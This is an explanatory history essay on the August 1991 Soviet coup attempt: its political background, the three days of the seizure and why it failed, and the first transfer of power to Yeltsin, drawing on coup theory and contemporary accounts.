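# The August 1991 Soviet coup: how a failed seizure of power can destroy the order around it

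## The Soviet order on the eve of the coup

In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials tried to take power from the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They called themselves the State Committee for the State of Emergency, or Emergency Committee (GKChP in its Russian initials). They announced on 19 August that they were in charge, and within three days they had lost. By the end of December, the Soviet Union had broken up into fifteen independent states. The Committee had acted to hold the country together but seems to have hastened its end, partly because of the condition the country was already in.

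### How the Union was ruled

For most of Soviet history, the Communist Party governed everything. In 1985, according to the historian David Hoffmann's *The Soviet Collapse*, the Party had a monopoly on political power, ran the economy through an enormous state bureaucracy, and commanded a pervasive security apparatus and the world's largest military. The country was formally a federation of fifteen republics, each with its own parliament and government, but the federal structure meant little as long as the Party decided who ran the republics. Russia, the largest, held about half the population.

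By mid-1991, "the Union" had come to mean the central state in Moscow, as distinct from the republics. It consisted of Gorbachev as president, a Cabinet of Ministers under Prime Minister Valentin Pavlov, nearly eighty ministries and state committees, and a parliament whose standing chamber, the Supreme Soviet, was chaired by Anatoly Lukyanov. It also had the army under Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, the police under Interior Minister Boris Pugo, and the KGB, which combined secret police and foreign intelligence, under Vladimir Kryuchkov. Hoffmann notes that conservatives had forced Gorbachev to accept hardliners into his cabinet in 1990.

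The Emergency Committee came largely from this group. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, an American-funded broadcaster, listed the members in its bulletin *Daily Report No. 156* (1991) on the first day of the coup. They were Pavlov, Yazov, Pugo, Kryuchkov, Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the deputy head of the Defense Council, and one man each for the collective farms and the arms industry. All eight were Communists, but none explicitly represented the Party.

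### How the Party lost its grip

Gorbachev became general secretary, the Party's leader, in March 1985. His program combined *perestroika* (the restructuring of the economy), *glasnost* (the lifting of censorship), and democratization. He came to believe that conservative Party officials were the chief obstacle to it. According to *Do We Have a Winner*, the political scientist Andrew Barnes's 2011 review of the English-language scholarship on the Soviet collapse, Gorbachev responded in 1988 by shrinking the Party's central apparatus and reducing its powers. Elections to lower Party posts followed, then elections to state legislatures, and then the Party gave up the "leading role" that the constitution had guaranteed it. Barnes thinks the end of the Party's monopoly follows from these steps almost by definition, since no party keeps a monopoly in an open political system unless someone reverses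 the opening.

Barnes also argues that Gorbachev misread why the economic reforms were failing. Managers and ministers were using their new freedoms to take assets from the state through embezzlement, arbitrage, unmonitored loans and private deals over whole enterprises. Gorbachev took the poor results as a sign of obstruction and devolved still more authority, which made the losses worse.

It is uncertain how much control Gorbachev still had over the Party by August 1991. Aleksandr Yakovlev, once his closest ally in reform, said on 16 August that Gorbachev exercised control in the country as president but controlled the Party as general secretary "only to a very small extent." Yakovlev was hardly neutral, because a Party commission had just recommended expelling him and he had resigned in response. But he also warned that week that a Stalinist group in the leadership was preparing a coup.

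Gorbachev also had not planned for elections to give the republics' parliaments, and in several cases their presidents, a popular mandate that he lacked. Deputies had elected him president in March 1990, and he had resisted a popular election for the post.

Boris Yeltsin took advantage of this. A former Party boss who had turned against the Party's privileges and what he called Gorbachev's half-measures, he led the Russian parliament when it declared the republic sovereign in June 1990. He was elected president of Russia on 12 June 1991 and took office on 10 July (Russian Life, 2016). From then on, Moscow had two presidents and two governments, and only Yeltsin had won a popular vote. Russia had become a rival authority, with its own claim to be obeyed and the ability to take over if the Soviet government faltered.

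The rivalry was practical as well as symbolic. Russia's parliament passed laws that contradicted Union laws, in what people at the time called the "war of laws." Yeltsin's government offered lower taxes and lighter regulation to state enterprises that acknowledged Russian rather than Soviet authority. It also raised coal miners' wages. Pavlov complained on 13 August that miners in Russia's Kuzbass coalfield now earned four to five times as much as those in Karaganda, in Kazakhstan. But Russia lacked force and had only a limited presence on the air. The Union still ran Central Television, which kept Yeltsin off the screen except in news items.

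### The republics and the March referendum

Six republics were already moving to leave the Soviet Union. Lithuania had declared independence in March 1990. Estonia, Latvia and Georgia had held votes on independence by the end of March 1991, Armenia had scheduled one for September, and Moldova had proclaimed its sovereignty. Soviet troops had used force in Tbilisi, Georgia, in April 1989 and in Vilnius, Lithuania, in January 1991, without stopping either republic's independence movement.

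Gorbachev tried to answer them with a referendum, the only nationwide one the Soviet Union held. On 17 March 1991 voters said whether they considered it necessary to preserve the Union "as a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics" with full rights for people of every nationality. About 148.6 million people took part, 80 percent of registered voters, and 77.85 percent of the valid votes were in favor.

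That figure covers only nine of the fifteen republics. The authorities in the other six boycotted the vote, and pro-Soviet organizations ran the few polling stations there without official approval. Armenia's total was 3,549 ballots. Support was also low in some of the places that mattered most for a struggle over central power: 50 percent in Moscow, just over 50 percent in Leningrad, 45 percent in Kyiv and 16 percent in the west Ukrainian region of Lviv.

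The positions on the New Union Treaty in the table come from the Los Angeles Times article *New Soviet Federal Treaty Completed* (1991), which surveyed all fifteen republics in late July.

| Republic | "Yes" on 17 March | Own vote on independence | Position on the treaty, July 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 73.0% | none | would sign |
| Ukraine | 71.5% | none yet | leaders in favor; parliament had put off debate until autumn |
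| Byelorussia | 83.7% | none | would sign |
| Azerbaijan | 94.1% | none | would sign |
| Kazakhstan, Kirghizia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan | 94.7% to 98.3% | none | would sign |
| Armenia | boycott | due 21 September | undecided until that vote |
| Georgia | boycott | 99.5% in favor, 31 March | refused |
| Moldova | boycott | none | refused |
| Estonia | boycott | 78% in favor, 3 March | refused |
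| Latvia | boycott | 75% in favor, 3 March | refused |
| Lithuania | boycott | 93% in favor, 9 February | refused |

The result is hard to interpret because the question combined preserving the Union with the sovereignty of its members, so a voter could say yes to support either. On the same day, more than 80 percent of voters in Ukraine also approved a second question that tied membership in the Union to Ukraine's own declaration of sovereignty. Russia's ballot included an extra question on whether the republic should have a directly elected president. Gorbachev had called the referendum to strengthen the Union, but the vote in Russia also led to the presidency that Yeltsin won in June.

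Gorbachev took the result of the March 1991 referendum as a mandate for a looser federation. In its August appeal, the Emergency Committee said the same result had been trampled on, referring to the new union treaty.

### Shortages and money

National output fell by roughly 10 percent and prices rose by over 50 percent, according to Russian Life. Food and medicine were scarce, people stood in long lines for basic goods, and fuel stocks were as much as 50 percent below the estimated need for the coming winter.

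Barnes explains how the reforms contributed to the shortages. Enterprises could now use cooperatives to pay higher wages in cash. "Pocket banks" lent central bank money to their affiliated firms at interest rates below inflation. The state kept lending without restraint and then forgave the debts, including about 70 billion rubles of bad farm loans in both 1989 and 1990. Farm production subsidies alone had reached about 11 percent of GDP. All this put far more money into people's hands while the state still fixed most prices, so goods ran out. The government kept promising to raise prices later, so people hoarded. When Pavlov raised prices on 2 April, workers in several industries went on strike. The coal miners had already been on strike for over a month.

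A reform known as self-financing gave the republics the power to tax and spend on their own account. They used it to withhold revenue from the Union, which worsened the budget crisis. The republics had budget troubles too. Pavlov said that Russia was already 81 billion rubles in deficit and that its new wage agreements would add another 25 billion.

None of this settles whether the Union was already doomed. Barnes points out that many governments have survived worse, including the Bolsheviks after 1917 and Russia in the 1990s.

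### The New Union Treaty

In April Gorbachev turned from force and hardline allies to negotiation. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Nine Plus One Agreement*, dates the turn to 23 April, when Gorbachev met the leaders of the nine republics willing to attend. The talks continued until late July at Novo-Ogaryovo, the government estate outside Moscow that gave them their name. They produced a treaty to replace the one that had founded the Soviet Union in 1922.

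The proposed treaty would have renamed the country the Union of Soviet Sovereign Republics, dropping "Socialist" but keeping the initials. Each member would be a sovereign state that delegated certain powers to the Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Treaty Would Divide Powers in the Soviet Union* summarizes the third draft, as it stood in early July. The Union would keep defense, the conduct of foreign policy, the currency, the Union budget, and the gold and diamond reserves. The Union and the republics would jointly set security, foreign, monetary and energy policy. The republics would own the land and everything under it, and hold every power not listed in the treaty. Voters would choose the Union president directly, for at most two five-year terms, and a constitutional court would settle disputes.

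A dispute over taxes nearly ended the talks. Yeltsin wanted only the republics to levy taxes, which would have left the Union dependent on their contributions. On the night of 23 July he gave way and accepted federal taxes, but the republics would have the right to oversee how the Union spent them. The negotiators were still working out the exact formula the next day.

Accounts differ on whether Union or republic law would have prevailed under the treaty. Siegelbaum reads the published text as placing republic laws above Union laws. Lukyanov, who opposed the treaty, objected more narrowly that republics would be able to suspend Union laws and so prolong the war of laws. Under either reading, the treaty would have left the Union parliament much weaker.

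There was also a dispute over the twenty "autonomous republics," such as Tatarstan and Bashkiria, that lay inside the larger republics. Most were in Russia, and their leaders looked to Gorbachev to protect their status. Vladimir Isakov, a critic of Yeltsin, reconstructs the session of 23 July in his chronicle of the breakup, *Расчлененка. Кто и как развалил Советский Союз* (1998). The leaders argued for hours over a single clause on how a republic should relate to another republic inside it. Gorbachev told them that any more freedom than the draft allowed would lead to disintegration. The formula they settled on left out Russia's own constitution. Isakov alleges that Yeltsin wanted the treaty signed while Russia's parliament was in recess, so that deputies would face an accomplished fact. The motive is Isakov's inference, though RFE/RL did record opposition to the treaty among Russian deputies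 in the days before the coup. RFE/RL (1991) reported later in August that Tatarstan had still not agreed to sign as part of Russia's delegation.

Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were due to sign the treaty in Moscow on 20 August, with other republics to follow. On 17 August, Yeltsin and the Kazakh president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, said that they disliked the compromise clauses and hoped to cut the Union's power further. Ukraine might not sign at all, and Gorbachev's adviser on the treaty, a Ukrainian, admitted that this spoiled his pleasure in the result.

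The Union government officials who objected to the draft treaty stood to lose their posts, but their objections had substance. Viktor Gerashchenko, the head of the state bank, called the lack of adequate monetary provisions a big mistake and hinted that he would resign. The Cabinet's inner circle met without Gorbachev and declared that the draft would strip the center of power and destroy the country's economic and political integrity.

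### What "the order" was

The Cabinet's statement equated the power of the center with the survival of the country, but the two were separable, and much of what happened after August depended on the difference. An order here means the arrangements by which a state is ruled: who governs, which bodies enforce decisions, and which territories belong to it. In August 1991 the word could mean Gorbachev's leadership, which the plotters attacked, or the Party-run Union, with its ministries, planners and security services, which they wanted to keep. It could also mean the Soviet state, the single country with one army and one currency that contained both. The treaty would have given up much of the Party-run Union to keep nine republics inside the state, and the plotters were unwilling to accept that.

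Barnes makes a related distinction between regime type (in the Soviet case, dictatorship by a communist party), state capacity (the ability to govern, which can fail in one field and hold in another) and territorial integrity. China and Vietnam transformed their economies and kept party rule. Mexico's government gave up much of its control over the economy without losing territory. His most telling comparison is with Russia after 1991, where the late Union's plundering of state assets continued, in some respects in a worse form, but the country did not break apart. The loss of economic control therefore does not by itself explain the Union's dissolution. Barnes puts more weight on reforms that moved elections, taxes and ministries to the republics.

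Each component also broke down at a different time. The Party had lost its monopoly by 1990 at the latest. Control over the economy had been weakening since the enterprise laws passed before 1988. The Union's outlying territory was in dispute, but the Union did not dissolve until December 1991. The army, the KGB and the police stayed intact almost to the end, and in mid-August they still answered to Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo.

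## 18 to 21 August 1991: how the seizure was attempted and why it failed

The KGB began considering a coup in September 1990, almost a year before the Emergency Committee appeared. On 11 December Kryuchkov told two of his officers to prepare measures for a state of emergency. These may not have been aimed at Gorbachev, who was himself relying on the hardliners that winter. After the violence in Vilnius in January 1991, several of his ministers hoped he would declare the emergency himself. Stephen Foye (1991), in *A Lesson in Ineptitude*, an analysis from the week of the coup, thinks Gorbachev's alliance with the hardliners produced a joint internal security force from the KGB, the Interior Ministry and elite army units. When Gorbachev returned to the reformers in the spring, he left that force and its commanders in place.

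### The deadline

The ministers first sought extraordinary powers from the Supreme Soviet. Pavlov made the request on 17 June, and that month Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo condemned perestroika in a closed session. Moscow's mayor, Gavriil Popov, told the American ambassador that a coup was coming, and the ambassador tried to warn Gorbachev. Gorbachev blocked Pavlov's request, joked to his Cabinet that "the coup is over," and left all four ministers in their posts.

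On 29 July Gorbachev met Yeltsin and Nazarbaev at Novo-Ogaryovo to discuss what would follow the signing of the New Union Treaty, due on 20 August. They agreed that Pavlov, Kryuchkov, Pugo and Yanaev would be removed, and that Nazarbaev would become prime minister. Accounts differ on Yazov. In one, Yeltsin wanted him removed too and Gorbachev refused. The KGB was listening, so the men who thought the treaty would destroy the country now also knew that they would lose their jobs at about the time it took effect.

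It is hard to say which of the two moved them more. Pavlov said he was ready to resign but still joined the plot. Yazov told his interrogators that he had feared the breakup of the Union. General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the ground forces, complained to Gorbachev that the treaty contradicted the March referendum.

Even so, Kryuchkov hesitated. On 6 August he asked KGB analysts how the public would react to a state of emergency, and they predicted a largely negative reaction and a worsening economy. He seems to have hoped that Gorbachev and Yeltsin would quarrel before the signing. On 14 August the KGB tapped a telephone call which showed that they had not, and he began detailed planning that day, five days before the tanks moved. On 17 August he gathered a wider group at a KGB safe house and told them about the coming dismissals. Pavlov and others later testified that nobody there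 discussed removing Gorbachev, and that they meant only to persuade him to declare an emergency. The testimony was self-serving, but it fits what happened next, when Gorbachev refused and they had no agreed response.

The plotters' preparations were uneven. They ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs and 300,000 arrest forms, emptied Lefortovo prison and doubled the pay of KGB staff. But they did not tell Yanaev, whose signature was meant to make the seizure look legal, until the evening before. Foye reports that American officials suggested the plotters had to start a day earlier than planned, so that the reliable KGB and Interior Ministry troops arrived too late and the Committee had to use soldiers whose loyalty it had not secured. This was speculation at the time, though five days is very little time for an operation on this scale.

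### The visit to Crimea

Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, on the Crimean coast, and due back in Moscow on 19 August. At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August the plotters cut his telephones and his link to the nuclear command system. Minutes later, the head of the KGB's bodyguard service let in four visitors: Varennikov, Oleg Baklanov of the Defense Council, the Party secretary Oleg Shenin, and Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin. They told him to declare a state of emergency or hand his powers to Yanaev.

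Accounts of Gorbachev's answer differ. He always maintained that he refused outright, but Varennikov remembered him saying "Damn you. Do what you want," which is closer to permission. The evidence favors Gorbachev's account. Witnesses at the villa testified that the visitors left disappointed and nervous. *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (Savranskaya 2011) cites the diary of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who was with him and recorded that he refused to cooperate and demanded to return and face the Supreme Soviet.

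The visitors left Gorbachev under guard and flew back to the Kremlin, where the group argued before deciding to announce that he was ill. Yanaev objected that there was no sign of this and that he himself did not feel ready to be president. The others told him that they would share responsibility, and at 11:25 that night he signed the decree making him acting president.

### 19 August

Yazov sent a coded order to the armed forces at about 4:30 in the morning, according to a text later published in a Moscow newspaper and quoted in *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991). The order cancelled leave, put troops on alert and told them to cooperate with the KGB and the police. The radio announced the state of emergency just before six. At six Yazov met his generals, most of whom knew nothing of the plan, and allowed no questions. Tanks and armored carriers from three elite divisions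 began moving into the capital.

Kryuchkov had meanwhile sent sixty men of Alpha Group, the KGB's commando unit, towards the country house outside Moscow where Yeltsin was staying. He called them off because he feared the reaction to an arrest and still thought Yeltsin might side with the Committee against Gorbachev. Yeltsin drove into Moscow unhindered. At the Committee's first meeting, at ten, Kryuchkov reported that Yeltsin had refused by telephone to cooperate, and said this was no great concern. In *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, a review of Robert Service's new history, Victor Sebestyen (2026) says the plotters had a list of fifty "troublemakers" to arrest, with Yeltsin's name first, and caught none of them.

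They also did not occupy the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. In *The Firebird*, his memoir of his years as Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev (2019) recalls that the physicist Yuri Ryzhov walked into the empty, unguarded building that day and began telephoning friends from the democratic clubs. At least thirty scientists, lawyers, film stars and journalists soon joined him.

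Yeltsin, his prime minister Ivan Silaev and the acting head of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, had by then signed an "Appeal to the Citizens of Russia," which condemned the coup and called for a general strike. Yeltsin's bodyguard, Alexander Korzhakov, told The Moscow Times (2016) that they had decided to read it from the White House steps rather than over the radio, and that Yeltsin then noticed a tank nearby. Yeltsin climbed onto it and read the appeal at about 12:50 p.m. Savranskaya says the vehicle was an armored personnel carrier. Few people heard him. An eyewitness wrote in The Independent that the words hardly mattered compared with the picture, which foreign cameras had sent around the world within the hour.

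The Committee also failed to get clear support outside Moscow. Varennikov flew to Kyiv to press Leonid Kravchuk, who chaired Ukraine's parliament, to declare an emergency there. Kravchuk stalled by raising questions of parliamentary procedure, and said on television that evening that Ukraine had declared no emergency. In Leningrad, the district commander, Viktor Samsonov, went on television twice to support the coup. The mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, then pushed past the guard into Samsonov's office, where Samsonov agreed to keep his troops out of the city.

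### 20 and 21 August

The crowd around the White House grew through the second day. Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador, kept a diary of the coup, and in *The dog days of the Soviet Union* he gives a colleague's estimate of perhaps 200,000 people there that afternoon. He says the barricades were made of park railings, bits of tree and a playground climbing frame, and that an army bulldozer parked near his embassy could have swept them away. At about five, people inside the building began telephoning to say they expected an attack. The Committee imposed a night curfew and announced that Pavlov was ill.

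Soon after midnight, six armored vehicles on the inner ring road became trapped in an underpass a few hundred meters from the parliament. People tried to stop them, somebody set one on fire, and soldiers started shooting. Three young civilians died, two of them shot and one crushed. The crew surrendered to a Russian deputy, who feared that the crowd would lynch them.

The Committee had planned to storm the White House that night with Alpha Group, paratroopers and Interior Ministry troops, but they never attacked. In two telephone calls in the early hours, Kryuchkov assured Yeltsin's aide Gennady Burbulis that there would be no attack.

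At eight on the morning of 21 August the high command met under Yazov. The heads of the air force, the navy and the strategic rocket forces called for a withdrawal from Moscow, and the meeting ordered one at about nine. Yazov's deputy Yurii Yashin remembered him as "tense and very agitated," and said the generals also asked Yazov to leave the Committee. Yashin was trying to clear the army's name, so his account probably flatters it, but the meeting did order the withdrawal. Braithwaite's *The dog days of the Soviet Union (2)* describes some twenty miles of armor leaving the city that afternoon.

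Kryuchkov, Yazov, Lukyanov and the Party's deputy leader flew to Crimea to negotiate with Gorbachev, who would not see them until a Russian delegation had arrived. Gorbachev landed in Moscow at about two in the morning on 22 August. By that day Pugo had shot himself, most of the other leaders were in custody, and three who had parliamentary immunity were answering questions.

### Coups as coordination games

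The Committee commanded the army, the police, the KGB and the national broadcaster, but it lost in under three days to Boris Yeltsin, who had a few tanks and a telephone. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers the best-known explanation. It draws on a database of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and close studies of the Soviet coup and seven attempts in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), by the historian Danny Orbach, sets out Singh's argument and its weak points.

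Singh calls a coup a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where everyone "has an incentive to do what others are doing," in a passage quoted by the political science site Good Authority. The Ghanaian officers he interviewed mostly told him that their politics had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the side that was going to win, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh therefore rejects the older view of a coup as an election among the powerful, in which officers back the side they agree with. He also rejects the view of a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skillful side wins. The two sides belong to the same army and want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid serious fighting and usually give up once the other side gains the advantage.

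A small calculation shows why this makes personal opinion matter less. Suppose an officer gains R if he backs the winning side, loses L if he backs the losing one, and thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Supporting it is worth pR − (1 − p)L to him, and opposing it is worth (1 − p)R − pL, so he does better to support it when p is above one half. If he also likes the plotters' aims, and this adds v to the value of supporting them, the threshold drops to 1/2 − v/(2(R + L)). When the stakes are promotion or prison, R + L is large and v makes little difference. With R + L at 100 and v at 10, he supports the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 45 percent, instead of 50.

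But p depends on what all the other officers will do, and each of them is making the same guess. If everyone expects the coup to succeed, everyone joins and it succeeds, but if the same officers, with the same opinions, all expect it to fail, it fails. Public information tips them one way or the other. An officer who hears a rumor learns something about the coup, while one who hears a national broadcast also learns that every other officer has just heard the same thing, and that they know he has heard it. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

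Singh concludes from this that plotters should seize the main broadcasting station and use it to say that they have already won and that everyone who matters is with them. Justifying their cause would waste airtime. Senior generals have the best chance, because they can convince the chain of command that the coup has already succeeded before anyone has to fight.

By that standard the Committee started with nearly everything it needed. It then broadcast an "Appeal to the Soviet People" about a "mortal danger" to the motherland, which was an argument for acting but gave commanders no reason to think the outcome was settled. Yeltsin's decrees that day declared the Committee's orders void and made those who took part liable to prosecution. This raised L for anyone who chose the Committee and turned out to be wrong.

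### How the Committee lost the airwaves

*Televorot*, Victoria Bonnell and Gregory Freidin's 1993 study of the television coverage, reports that the head of state broadcasting telephoned the deputy director of the TASS news agency at one in the morning. By two, the chief editor of *Vremia*, the nightly news, had been woken. Paratroopers surrounded the television center at dawn. Announcers went back to the stiff delivery of the years before glasnost, and Central Television showed *Swan Lake* between decrees. Before perestroika, the broadcaster had put on classical music and ballet when a leader died, so viewers could tell that something grave had happened, but not who was winning.

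The Committee never controlled all radio broadcasting. Yeltsin's supporters broadcast from the White House, and the independent station Ekho Moskvy returned to the air each time the authorities closed it. Radio Liberty and the BBC came in on short wave. An eyewitness account from Radio Liberty (1991) describes the station's five o'clock news coming from under a cluster of umbrellas near the barricades on the first afternoon. The broadcasts also reached officials. Iain Elliot, who was in Moscow, reported that a politics lecturer recorded Yeltsin's first decree from Radio Liberty and played it to the local council in Dubna, a town north of the capital. The council's executive committee put the decree into effect at once.

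Telephones and fax machines kept working too. Ivan Laptiev, a senior Soviet parliamentarian, told Braithwaite that Soviet technology was so primitive that the Party, the KGB and the president each had a separate telephone network, and nobody could cut them all off together. Cutting off a single villa in Crimea, as the plotters had done, was much easier.

The first serious damage to the Committee on television came from its own press conference, which Yanaev and several colleagues gave at the Foreign Ministry in the early evening of 19 August. State television carried it live, though Bonnell and Freidin think the men on the platform may not have known that. Afterwards, while the cameras were still running, a reporter asked whether viewers would see it in full, and Yanaev replied that it was not up to him. Tatiana Malkina, a reporter who had turned twenty-four that day, asked whether they understood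 that they had carried out a coup. A *Pravda* journalist worked the news of Yeltsin's strike call into his question while distancing himself from it. Yanaev's hands shook, and any officer watching could see that the acting president was frightened and assume that his fellow officers had seen it too.

Three hours later *Vremia* opened with the decrees again, then ran a report by Sergei Medvedev from the streets. It showed Yeltsin on the tank, people building barricades, and a soldier holding up an empty magazine and saying he would not shoot. Medvedev promised more "if we have the chance." Ann Cooper, then Moscow bureau chief for the American network NPR, called the report the first clear signal that the hardliners might fail (Columbia Journalism Review, 2011). Bonnell and Freidin put the program's usual audience at 150 million, more than 80 percent of Soviet adults. Until then, news of Yeltsin's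 stand had reached only Muscovites, foreigners and people with short-wave radios. Medvedev lost his job over the report but had it back by Wednesday.

On 20 August the Committee banned broadcasts by Russia's own channels, naming Ekho Moskvy in particular, and that night's *Vremia* consisted of little more than announcements. But the printers at *Izvestia*, one of nine newspapers the Committee still allowed, refused to print the paper without Yeltsin's appeal and got their way. Even *Pravda* reported the foreign criticism. According to a recollection in The Moscow Times (2018), one day during the coup a young newsreader on Central Television used the three o'clock bulletin to report everything the resistance had been doing, because nobody was checking her script.

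The evening announcements on the second day may have done the Committee as much harm as the leaks, because they made it look as if it was losing. Pavlov was ill, and a rumor that Yazov had resigned on health grounds spread so widely that the Defense Ministry had to deny it.

### How much of the army changed sides

According to Orbach's summary, Singh argues that Yeltsin's camp won by misleading the public and the army into believing that officers and soldiers were deserting the Committee in great numbers. The military evidence mostly supports this. Yeltsin told the Russian parliament on 21 August that parts of three divisions supported him. The best-documented defection was by Major Sergey Evdokimov, a tank commander who brought six of his ten tanks to the White House after Russia's vice president persuaded him. Using press reports, Foye counted about thirty tanks and armored carriers there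 at one stage. Braithwaite judged that the ten tanks and ten carriers there on the last night were not a serious military force, though they were vital for morale.

Reporters and diplomats took the paratroopers who appeared at the parliament under General Alexander Lebed for defectors. Yeltsin had telephoned Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne forces, early on the first morning to ask for protection. But Yazov, the defense minister, said in 1994 that Grachev had then called him to ask for permission, and that both Grachev and Lebed had behaved correctly from his point of view. If so, the strongest sign that the army was splitting was partly a troop movement that Yazov knew about. The paratroopers had gone by the evening of 20 August.

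The same evidence makes it hard to conclude, as many accounts do, that soldiers' consciences decided the outcome. Sebestyen, for example, writes that the army's refusal to fire on civilians guaranteed the coup's failure. Soldiers were certainly reluctant, and told reporters that they would not shoot. Many said they had no ammunition. Braithwaite heard one conscript near the Kremlin tell a passer-by that his officers had announced a training exercise and that he had learned about the emergency only on reaching Moscow. Yet the chief of staff of the Moscow district, who himself thought the coup hopeless and criminal, said that commanders and men had carried out every order from the minister exactly. An air force colonel who sat in the Soviet parliament thought the army would have obeyed any order, but the Committee never tested this by ordering it to fire on the crowd.

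Alpha Group is the most likely exception. Its commander and several officers said within a week that they had refused to storm the White House. Siegelbaum, in *The August Coup*, also gives weight to refusals by soldiers and KGB units. The Alpha officers may be telling the truth, but by the time they spoke, the Committee was in jail and almost everyone in Moscow with a rank or an office was saying he had resisted.

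Doubts among the generals are easier to establish, because some of them acted on theirs before the outcome was clear. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who headed the air force, opposed the coup from the start, but at the first ministry meeting he saw nobody he could safely tell and concluded that allies would be hard to find. Later he and Grachev agreed not to carry out any order that would have irreparable results. When Shaposhnikov suggested sending paratroopers against the Kremlin, Grachev doubted that it would work. On 20 August Vladislav Achalov, one of the plotters' keenest supporters in the Defense Ministry, argued most forcefully that storming the parliament could not succeed. He had changed his estimate of the odds, as one would expect from Singh's theory, and nothing suggests that he had changed his mind about Yeltsin.

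John Lepingwell (1992), in *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, attributes the army's paralysis to its officers' long-standing professionalism, which led them to regard politics as outside their job. He argues that threats to the army's autonomy and the country's unity drew some officers into the coup, but professionalism made the rest slow to act once they were involved. This could explain why so many commanders moved their troops as ordered and did nothing more.

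Singh's theory also has trouble with this case, because the coup-as-election view predicts the same result. Yeltsin was more popular than the Committee, and Foye thinks many officers had voted for him in June. But the behavior of people who agreed with the plotters counts against the coup-as-election view. Neither the Communist Party leadership nor Soyuz, the main hardline group of deputies, publicly supported them, and Mikhail Moiseev, the conservative chief of the general staff, avoided taking a side until the coup was over. Orbach objects that a theory built on seven Ghanaian cases and one Soviet one may underrate ideology and civilians. He points out that in Tokyo in February 1936, the emperor's word ended a military revolt because no officer could conceive of defying it. As Russia's elected president, Yeltsin had nothing like the emperor's standing, but he had a stronger claim to be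 obeyed than anyone on the Committee, and this must have affected which side officers expected others to choose.

### What the crowd did

Singh thinks street demonstrations rarely stop a coup, but Brian Martin, who studies nonviolent resistance, thinks historians have given civilians too little credit for stopping the August coup. He describes deputies who toured bases around Moscow with Yeltsin's decrees, Leningrad taxi drivers who used their radios to help watch for tanks, and banned newspapers that put out a gazette with a circulation of at least 100,000. People at the barricades gave the conscripts sweets and cigarettes and argued with them. Burbulis also named civilian resistance as one of the crucial factors in the coup's failure.

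The general strike Yeltsin called for did not happen. The popular response to his call was limited, according to civilresistance.info's note on *Eternal Russia*, a 1994 book with an eyewitness chapter on the coup. Braithwaite saw no serious preparation at the White House and thought its defenders could at most become martyrs.

The crowd still mattered a great deal. Alpha Group could probably have taken the building, but the commanders who would have had to do it knew they would have to kill hundreds of people or more in front of foreign cameras. Medvedev also broadcast pictures of the crowd, which grew on the second day, when a frightened public would have gone home. Laptiev told Braithwaite that the plotters had sincerely believed ordinary people wanted an "iron hand," and that they began to see they were losing when the crowd kept growing. Martin is cautious about how far the arguments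 at the barricades changed soldiers' minds, but he says they at least encouraged men who had never been comfortable with the coup.

### The plotters' nerve

Many observers at the time blamed the coup's failure on its leaders. An eyewitness in The New World says they lacked the guts to settle matters by storming the White House. Foye thought their only real chance had been for security troops to crush opposition quickly and brutally on the first day, as in Tiananmen Square, before other soldiers had time to waver. He believed that the Party, Soyuz and conservative generals such as Moiseev would then have supported them.

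After the first evening, indecision and coordination are hard to separate, because the officers learned something from each hesitation and their coolness gave the plotters more reason to hesitate. The order of events on the first morning is more useful for separating them. Kryuchkov called off Yeltsin's arrest before dawn on 19 August, before a crowd had gathered or Yeltsin had spoken from a tank, and while Kryuchkov fully controlled television. Yeltsin's campaign therefore cannot have caused that decision, and if he had been arrested, there would have been nobody to lead a campaign.

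Cowardice alone does not explain why the plotters left Yeltsin free. Kryuchkov's analysts had warned him about public opinion, and he was trying to pass off a seizure of power as a change of acting president. The Committee had called the Supreme Soviet for 26 August to approve the emergency, and the Soviet Union's constitutional watchdog had declared on *Vremia* that the emergency would be legal only with a two-thirds vote. Arresting the elected president of Russia at his country house would have ended the pretense within hours. The plotters had only five days to plan, and they prepared for little beyond a coup that most of the country could take for legal government.

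## 21 August to September 1991: how power passed to Yeltsin and the republics

Gorbachev was still president after the coup, but he had few people left to carry out his orders. His most senior ministers had turned on him, and most of them were in custody or soon would be. Yeltsin had a working government and most of the credit for defeating the coup. As Siegelbaum observes, its failure helped whoever could most persuasively claim to have defeated it. Obedience, money and offices moved from the Soviet government to the people who had saved it from the plotters. Much of this transfer took about a week.

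### 21 to 24 August

Power began passing to Yeltsin before Gorbachev was back in Moscow. Several regional leaders had supported the Emergency Committee, so on 21 August the Russian parliament authorized Yeltsin to appoint the heads of Russia's regions, although Russia's constitution gave him no such power. Two days later he dismissed four regional heads.

Gorbachev spent the morning of 22 August resting at his country house, and critics later asked why he had not gone straight to the White House. At a press conference that day, he still called the Party a progressive force. He appointed caretakers to run defense, the police and the KGB. His choice for defense was Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the general staff, who had avoided taking a side. Tens of thousands of people marched to Red Square, where Yeltsin called the coup "a lesson for us all, including President Gorbachev," according to the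 Los Angeles Times' *Coup Attempt's Aftermath*. That night a crowd pulled down the statue of Felix Dzerzhinsky, the founder of the Soviet secret police, outside KGB headquarters.

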